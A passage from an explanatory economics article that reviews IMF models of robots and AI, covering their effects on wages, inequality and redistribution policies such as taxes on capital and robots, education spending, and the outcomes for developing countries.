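where ΔQ is the extra output that the new technology yields from the same inputs and Δr is the change in the return on capital. Workers receive all the extra output if the return stays the same. In the IMF calibration, the two kinds of capital together are worth about 3.5 years of output. A 10% improvement in robots adds 0.4% to output, so a rise of little more than 0.1 percentage points in the return on capital is enough to cancel the workers' gain.

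Caselli and Manning treat a rising interest rate as hypothetical because they see no clear reason for technology to cause it. In the IMF model, technology raises the interest rate because capital takes time to build, and its owners earn more than 11% until there is enough of it. The main disagreement is over how long these high returns last.

### Who counts as low-skill?

In their 2016 article, Berg and colleagues defined skilled workers as people whom robots cannot easily replace, such as those with creativity or empathy, whatever their education. They assumed that robots could replace about half the workforce. For the simulations in the 2018 paper, however, they chose income shares and relative wages to match US data on workers with more and less education, with skilled workers earning twice as much as unskilled ones. Using education as a proxy for skill made sense when the jobs most at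 risk were those of drivers and cashiers, but it makes less sense if AI replaces junior programmers and analysts.

The US labor market offers some evidence of such a shift. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (reported in Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. AI is only one possible cause. Others are higher interest rates and the unusually large numbers of people many firms hired during the pandemic. More recent figures point the other way. Finance and professional services led job openings in October, though the overall rate of hiring did not change (Irwin 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job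 openings*).

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to examine which workers AI affects. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI does the work itself rather than assisting people. Some workers may therefore be easier to replace than others in the same profession, with experience mattering more than a degree.

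Some of those shut out seem to be crowding into other work, as displaced workers do in Models 2 and 4. Gioino (2026) reported in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* that graduates in fields exposed to AI were ending up in retail and food service. If the workers replaced by machines are well paid, Model 3's prediction about inequality also changes. Income would still move toward capital, but the pay gap between professionals and manual workers could narrow.

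The evidence is mixed on whether pay or employment adjusts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found large changes in employment and little change in pay, the reverse of what happens in the IMF models. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily. The decline was largest among the lowest earners and not significant among top earners. The two studies measure exposure to AI differently, and Edlich and Slok compare whole occupations, which could hide losses among young workers.

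Neither result translates directly into a value of σ2, which also depends on how much cheaper machine work has become. One of the clues that Berg and colleagues used in 2018 has also become less certain. Acemoglu and Restrepo's draft put job losses at 10.6 per robot, while the published version put them at 3.3 for the United States between 1993 and 2007, according to Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*. The two figures may not measure the same thing, however, since the earlier one counted only direct losses.

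## Could redistribution protect workers, and what did the IMF do next?

Output grows in every year of the benchmark simulation, so a government could in principle make up workers' lost pay and still leave capitalists better off. In their 2018 paper, Berg and colleagues discuss redistribution only in two footnotes and in their closing remarks, where they name policy as the first topic for further research. Later IMF papers covered redistribution, several of them using the same model.

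### What compensation would cost

The footnotes give the share of capitalists' additional income that a government would need in order to keep workers' income from falling. They cover the main case and its counterparts in Model 2.

| | Years 1–12 | Average over the low-wage phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 31–55% | 32.2% |
| Model 2, σ3 = 0.25 | 37–60% | 32.4% |
| Model 2, σ3 = 0.5 | 30–45% | 24.8% |
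| Model 2, σ3 = 1 | 17–26% | 14.5% |

The transfers are modest relative to the whole economy. In Model 1 they peak at 2.7% of GDP in year six and fall to 1% by year 17. Wages are roughly 60% of output, so the peak corresponds to a wage about 4.5% below its old level. The transfers would only maintain workers' previous income, so capitalists would still keep all of the growth until the wage recovers.

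The figures also depend on how the government raises the money. In Model 1 it cuts public services that only capitalists enjoy, and in Model 2 it charges a lump-sum tax, a fixed amount that does not depend on what anyone earns or owns. Neither method changes the return on an additional robot or warehouse, so capitalists have no reason to invest less. Most real taxes fall on income, profits or spending, so people can reduce what they owe by earning, investing or spending less. The footnotes therefore show that the gains are large enough to compensate workers, but not that a government could collect them without discouraging investment.

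The paper gives no figure for the transfers needed in Model 3, where the losses are largest. The low-skill wage there falls permanently by 26–56%, so restoring those workers' old income would take about 8–17% of initial output every year. Output grows by more than that, enough to fund the transfers, but the program would be permanent and several times the size of the temporary one in Model 1.

### Would a tax on capital pay for it?

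In their 2016 article, Berg and colleagues thought the advantages of a basic income funded by taxing capital were obvious, since higher output per person means that everyone could be better off. Their one reservation was that it had become easier for capital to escape taxes. By 2018 they also conjectured that taxing capital could do unusual damage to growth, because growth in their model comes mainly from accumulating capital, especially traditional capital, and only indirectly from better technology. They did not test this.

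The model's long-run equation supports the conjecture. Capitalists keep building until capital earns 6% after wear and tax. If the government takes 10% of their return after wear, capital must earn 11.7% before wear and tax, instead of 11%. The capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output, so the extra 0.7 percentage points come to 2.4% of output. Because prices equal costs, total wages must fall by that amount, which lowers them by about 3.9%. The tax raises slightly less than workers lose, because capitalists now hold less capital. Even if the government paid all the revenue to workers as a basic income, they would be a little worse off in the long run than without the tax.

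Redistribution looks more feasible during the transition, because much of the capital already exists and earns more than 11%. In 2018 Berg and colleagues suggested studying a tax on capital in those early years, with the revenue funding ownership shares for workers. This would bring workers closer to the ownership that Freeman had argued for.

*For the Benefit of All* (Berg, Bounader and colleagues, 2021) tested a range of taxes, though not the ownership shares. It builds directly on the 2018 paper. Its seven authors include Berg and Zanna, and they call the earlier model their "workhorse". In the 2021 model, people choose how much to work, and firms can charge more than their costs. Robots replace only unskilled workers and become four times as productive. Each policy package raises additional taxes worth 1% of GDP in the first period, and in most packages the government gives the money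 to unskilled workers.

- A tax on capital income or on wealth costs little output at first and a lot later.
- A tax on robots slows the replacement of unskilled workers and initially moves investment into traditional capital. After 30 years, income per person is about 3% lower than without the tax, and the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) is 2.5 points lower.
- A tax on the excess profits that firms earn from market power costs less output than a tax on capital income, because it does not directly lower the return on new investment.
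- A consumption tax does little harm to output but also does less than most of the others for social welfare.
- A higher tax on capital income that pays for lower taxes on unskilled wages raises output and reduces inequality for the first five years. Output is lower in the long run.

The worst option was a rule that kept the unskilled wage at its old level. Firms hired far fewer unskilled workers and automated faster, and output fell well below its level under any other package. In this model, protecting workers' incomes sacrifices much less output than protecting their wage.

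On a measure of social welfare that adds up everyone's well-being over 30 years, the robot tax ranked first, followed by the taxes on excess profits and capital income. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, later looked for the tax rates that maximize welfare in the long run. They found that the best rate is zero for both capital income and robots, because the lost investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. The longer horizon may explain some of this reversal, but other differences between the models probably matter too, since the 2021 paper reports that counting more than 30 years did not change its main result.

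Economists also disagree about when to tax capital. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* calculates which policy workers would choose in a model of the US economy. In the long run, they would tax capital more heavily than labor to fund a partial basic income. But during the transition, they would lower capital taxes and accept smaller transfers, whereas Berg and colleagues had an early capital tax in mind. Workers gain only 0.7% from this policy, measured in consumption.

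### Raising wages directly

Berg, Buffie and Zanna returned to policy with two more IMF economists in 2024. *Searching for Wage Growth* compares a cut in corporate tax, more public infrastructure and more spending on education, using a variant of Model 3 with international borrowing added. Each policy initially costs 1.5% of GDP. The government pays for it by reducing transfers to capitalists and skilled workers, which again does not discourage investment. Transfers to low-skill workers are not among the options, so the paper does not take the 2018 questions about basic income and ownership shares any further.

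It does make progress on the elasticities, which the authors now estimated from US data for 1967–2020. They used information and communication technology as a stand-in for robots, and routine and non-routine jobs as stand-ins for low-skill and skilled labor. Their method relies on how income shares move as firms use more robots per worker:

$$\ln\frac{\theta_Z}{\theta_L} = \text{constant} + \frac{\sigma_2-1}{\sigma_2}\,\ln\frac{Z}{L}$$

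The slope of this relationship gives the elasticity. In the data, 10% more robots per worker goes with about 6% more robot income relative to wages, which implies a σ2 of 2.54. The same approach gave 0.36 for σ1 and 0.32 for σ3.

These estimates strengthen the most pessimistic result from 2018. With σ1 and σ3 this low, and the income shares of the original Model 3, the low-skill wage falls permanently whenever σ2 is above roughly 0.75, and the estimate of σ2 is 2.54. That estimate is rough, because Berg and colleagues concede that computers and software are a poor proxy for robots, and some of their data series failed a standard test of whether variables that trend together are related.

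The three policies have very different effects on wages in the long run:

| Policy | Low-skill wage | Skilled wage |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax cut | −1.2% to +3.4% | Rises |
| Infrastructure | +4.1% to +8.5% | Rises |
| Education | +25% to +47% | Falls |

In a standard model without robots, the tax cut raises output and the wages of both low-skill and high-skill workers by 4%. With robots, output grows more, but low-skill workers get little of the gain. The return on robots declines only slowly as their number rises, so much of the new investment goes into robots, which compete with low-skill workers.

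Education reduces the number of people in that competition, because a quarter of low-skill workers eventually become skilled. Those who remain are scarcer, and they work with more traditional capital and a larger number of skilled colleagues. When σ2 is between 3 and 5, the low-skill wage rises even though the stock of robots grows by 69–196%.

Which policy is best depends partly on how much a government cares about the future. Infrastructure beats the tax cut in every case, because the government invests all of the money while capitalists consume part of their tax cut. Education has a lower direct return than infrastructure (7% against at least 10%), and its benefits arrive late. In the benchmark, where σ2 is 3, education beats infrastructure if the other two elasticities are 0.5 and the government discounts the future by less than about 4.5% a year, compared with 6% for private savers.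 If both elasticities are 1, infrastructure stays ahead. When Berg and colleagues gave extra weight to the incomes of low-skill workers, education came clearly first in three of the four cases they tried. In the version published by the *Review of Economic Dynamics*, Berg, Buffie and colleagues (2025) also found that education tends to do best in an economy with robots, though it comes last in one without them.

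In 2021, by contrast, education had been one of the weaker packages, partly because of two assumptions. Berg and colleagues paid for it with a tax on capital income, which reduced investment, and they assumed that spending 1% of GDP would turn only 4% of unskilled workers into skilled ones. In the 2024 model, spending 1.5% of GDP eventually does this for 25%, about four times as many per dollar. The case for education thus depends heavily on how well training works, and the 2024 paper relies on past returns to schooling to judge this. It also assumes that new graduates will have skills that machines complement. If AI is already replacing some junior white-collar workers, as recent hiring data may indicate, past returns could be a poor guide to future ones.

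### Countries with few robots

All these policies redistribute income within one country. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, asked what happens to poor countries when robots improve everywhere. They built on the 2018 model, adding a developing region that is less productive than the advanced one. But they dropped the split between workers and capitalists, so each region has a single household that both works and saves.

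Firms in rich countries use more robots because wages there are higher. In the model,

$$\frac{Z_A/L_A}{Z_D/L_D} = \left(\frac{w_A}{w_D}\right)^{\sigma}$$

where A is the advanced region, D the developing one, and σ the elasticity between robots and labor. If wages are ten times as high in the rich region and σ is 2, it has a hundred times as many robots per worker. Data on industrial robots in 43 countries show the same pattern, though less strongly: in 2010, manufacturing wages that were 10% higher went with about 17% more robots per worker.

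Better robots therefore add more to output in rich countries, and the income gap widens. Savers in the poor region also lend to the rich one, where investment now pays better. If σ is 3, this outflow is large enough to reduce the poor region's output for a time. Blocking the outflow would prevent most of the fall, but people in the poor region could no longer earn income from robots abroad.

A third problem is that poor countries' income may fall, even in the long run, when robots replace only unskilled workers. These countries specialize in goods that require a lot of unskilled labor, and the robots make such goods cheaper. Their governments could not tax most of the gains from automation, because the robots are in other countries.

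### The IMF's position in fall 2026

The IMF's best-known figures on AI come from separate research, a January 2024 staff note on generative AI. It estimated that almost 40% of jobs worldwide, and about 60% in advanced economies, were exposed to AI. The note starts from the tasks people do in each occupation, whereas Berg and colleagues start from how easily robots replace labor in general. Exposure also includes jobs in which AI would help the worker, so 40% is not a forecast of job losses. A second staff note, in June 2024, advised against special taxes on AI but favored stronger taxation of capital income in general, a position closer to the 2016 article than to the 2018 conjecture.

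In fall 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, again put the share of exposed jobs at 40% worldwide. She saw no apparent effect yet on the overall job market, but warned that income could shift from labor to capital. The 2018 paper's models have no unemployment, so a steady job market is compatible with them, and evidence against them would have to come from wages and income shares. Her warning about capital matches the paper's most consistent result, the fall in labor's share of income.
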